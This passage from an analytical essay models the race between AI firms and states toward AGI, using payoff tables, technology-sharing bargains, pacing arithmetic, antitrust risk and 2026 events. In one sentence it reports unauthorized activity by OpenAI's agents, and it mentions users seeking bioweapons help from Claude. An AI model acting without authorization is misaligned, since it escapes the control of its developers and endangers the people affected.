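Most of the models have two players, but at least four American companies compete at the frontier. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, studies what happens as the number of firms grows. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. If more firms share the same total resources,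 the industry spends more on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

An invented example shows one way this can happen. Suppose each firm chooses to be careful or fast. A fast firm is twice as likely to win as a careful one, but its system has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a careful firm's has a 10 per cent chance. A safe win is worth 100, and every firm loses 50 if there is a catastrophe, whoever causes it.

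| Number of firms | All careful | Fast while the rest are careful | All fast | Careful while the rest are fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 35 | 20 | 18.3 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 19 | 2.5 | −0.7 |
| 10 | 4 | 5.9 | −8 | −9.7 |

Going from two firms to four turns a trust dilemma, in which each firm will be careful if it expects the other to be, into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better to be fast whatever the rest do. A careful firm among many has only a small chance of winning, and its care does little to reduce a danger that comes mostly from the others.

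Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race. In a summary by her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm a firm whether or not the firm joined the race, so it may as well try to win. The reasoning is the same as in Tan's suicide region, but here the number of competitors determines whether firms reach that region.

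Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When the number of firms is below that same critical number, it also makes AGI safer when it arrives, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. One plausible reason is that a firm that expects to gain from AGI has more reason to spend extra money on making it safe. A limit on computing power could therefore delay AGI but raise the risk from each breakthrough in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

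More encouragingly for restraint, competitors in the newer model slow down if a firm can credibly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly. A public project that put safety first could have a similar effect. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, by contrast, a firm whose rival stops early does better to carry on alone. The results may differ because firms in the newer model choose how careful to be, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose only when to stop.

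Restraint is harder with more competitors, because each gains less from its own caution. The paper doesn't give the number of firms at which restraint would fail in practice. Its results also depend on firms having to trade speed against safety, but some safety work may also make a product better.

### Paying a laggard in technology

The leading firms and states are also unequal. In the preliminary paper *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leader could persuade a laggard to leave the race by sharing technology. In their model, two states accumulate knowledge through research, which costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which gives the first state to reach it a lasting advantage.

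Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If either side breaks the agreement, the race resumes. As long as the agreement holds, the leader is sure to win, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

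The bargain may require a moderate gap between the two states. In one of the paper's examples, a state that is one discovery behind refuses because it has too good a chance of overtaking the leader. When the gap is two discoveries, both accept. At three or more, the leader refuses because it is confident of winning anyway. If the harm from losing the race is 1 per period instead of 4, the leader refuses at every gap because it has less to fear from a race.

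Sharing technology with the laggard can work when paying it money would fail. A laggard that accepted money would fall further behind until it was no longer a threat, and the leader could then stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and break the deal while it still had a chance in the race, so the leader might never offer the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

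Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can survive even if the leader cannot observe secret research at all, when transformative AI is probably a long way off or when accidents are likely or very damaging. A secret programme would then be expensive, and an accident could expose it.

Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Several of those states could have built weapons within about a decade, and they insisted on guarantees of that access. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. However, security guarantees from allies and other factors also discouraged proliferation, and some studies find that civilian assistance made recipients more likely to seek weapons. The treaty also did not have to settle who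 would get the bomb first, because the nuclear powers already had it.

American policy in 2026 is nearly the opposite of this bargain. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the second-tier H200. In Stafford and Trager's model, a wide lead ends the race by itself only if ordinary AI advances are worth little. If they are very valuable, a laggard keeps researching however far behind it is. Kumari cites reports that Chinese open-source models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the previous year, and that some could handle about three quarters of the engineering tasks one firm tracked, at a fifth of the cost of American models. China therefore has good commercial reasons to continue even if it expects to lose the race to AGI.

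Inequality can make restraint easier if the leader is willing to share and the laggard is willing to come second. Neither condition seems to hold between the United States and China. A bargain between two companies, or between the United States and an ally, looks more feasible.

### Fast followers and open models

Amodei's limit on pacing can be expressed in numbers. If a leader slows to a fraction g of its former speed while the follower keeps to the leader's former speed, a lead of N months lasts N/(1 − g) months. A six-month lead would last six months under a complete halt, a year at half speed and two and a half years at 80 per cent. The leading companies therefore have some room for restraint without China's agreement, but less as the follower gets closer.

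The calculation assumes that the follower can advance just as fast on its own. A follower that mostly copies published methods or learns from the leader's products would slow down as it ran out of things to copy, so the leader could pause for longer without being overtaken.

Fast followers also weaken the motive to preempt, because a lead is worth less if a rival can catch up in a few months. However, more companies then have to join an agreement before it can stop the frontier from advancing.

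Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, extend this to organizations that no agreement covers. They also weaken the threat behind a technology-sharing bargain, because a leader cannot punish a follower by withholding what is already public. Whether they strengthen or weaken restraint overall depends on whether followers can push the frontier forward themselves or only catch up with it.

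### Danger that outlasts a halt

In most of the models, the hazard disappears once development stops. Several of the dangers reported in 2026 came from AI systems that already existed, and stopping further training would not stop people from misusing them. Martin mentions a report by Anthropic on users in unnamed countries who tried to use its Claude models for research that could help build biological weapons. OpenAI informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

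Return to the firm that earns 100 a year at a discount rate of 10 per cent, and suppose that its rival has already stopped. Progress would raise its profits by 8 per cent a year at a constant hazard of 12 per cent. These are its options:

| Choice | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Continue forever | 714 |
| Stop, and all danger ends | 1,000 |
| Stop, and half the hazard remains forever | 625 |
| Stop, and safety work removes the remaining hazard after two years on average | 909 |

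A halt that removes only half the hazard is no longer worthwhile, because the firm gives up 8 per cent growth to avoid a 6 per cent danger. Safety work during the halt makes stopping the better choice again. The case for restraint depends on what happens after training stops, including whether the firm withdraws dangerous products and repairs weak safeguards. OpenAI's September pause was more useful than a pause in training alone because it also covered the use of frontier models inside the company.

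Stolen models create a harder problem, because the thief's copy remains dangerous even if the original developer shuts its own down. If each holder of a model independently had a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster with it, 20 holders would together create an 18 per cent annual risk. An open-weight release can have the same effect, and its developer cannot recall it. A thief may also continue development from the stolen copy, so the frontier may keep advancing even if the original developer halts.

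Persistent danger makes restraint harder once dangerous systems exist, because each side gains less safety by stopping. It also makes stopping before then more valuable.

### Companies, governments and competition law

In these models, a state is a single player that knows its own interests and controls its developers. The United States has several competing companies, and its officials do not always agree. According to AsiaOne, Bessent had voiced differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, although he later played them down. If a pause required the consent of four companies, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of all four agreeing would be 41 per cent. A government that could order all four to pause would not need their consent, but the US government opposes a slowdown.

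Private agreements also carry legal risk under competition law. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a conspiracy between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which would raise issues under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Existing exceptions for joint research give only partial protection. Nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers.

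Even a modest legal risk can discourage restraint. In the trust dilemma above, a firm would hold back only if it was at least two thirds sure that its rival would too. An expected legal cost of 1.5 for joint restraint would lower the payoff from 10 to 8.5 and raise that threshold to 89 per cent. If the cost exceeded 2, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

Officials doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it could protect the largest companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy under which companies can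 share information about cyber threats. That policy is a useful precedent for sharing technical warnings, but it doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop a model or when to release it. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such an agreement needed special protection.

The law therefore makes it harder for firms to stop together, but leaves each free to stop first and hope that others follow. Legislation that imposed the same limits on every firm would avoid this problem. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may be one reason companies call for regulation. Common rules would reduce the pressure on each company to give up safety for speed, so these calls may be partly self-interested.

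Companies are not single players either. Three OpenAI researchers said in October that the company had fired them, and complained that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work. If other employees share that fear, they may be slower to report a secret violation, which would weaken any agreement that relies on whistleblowers.

### Disagreement about the size of the danger

The players in most of the models also agree about the risk, while people involved in frontier AI disagree about it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and a senior safety researcher still at the company echoed him. Two months later, Trump described the technology as "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management.

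One side's confidence that the danger is small can be enough to prevent restraint. Suppose A has the payoffs of the trust dilemma, but B thinks the danger is small and so expects 11 from racing alone instead of 8. B will race even if it is certain that A will hold back. A knows this and races too, although it would have kept an agreement with a rival that shared its fears. More trust would not help, because A already understands B's intentions correctly.

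Washington and Beijing could bring their estimates of the danger closer together by sharing evidence through the incident channel and the exchange of testing methods, even if neither trusts the other. Sharing evidence could also reveal how capable each side's systems are, which may intensify a close race.

The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of whether an accident can change minds. Tan had doubted that a warning shot would slow the race without new rules. Amodei cited the attack as one of his main reasons for pacing, and his rivals endorsed the idea within a day. The White House still rejected a slowdown, and OpenAI was training its most advanced models again by October.
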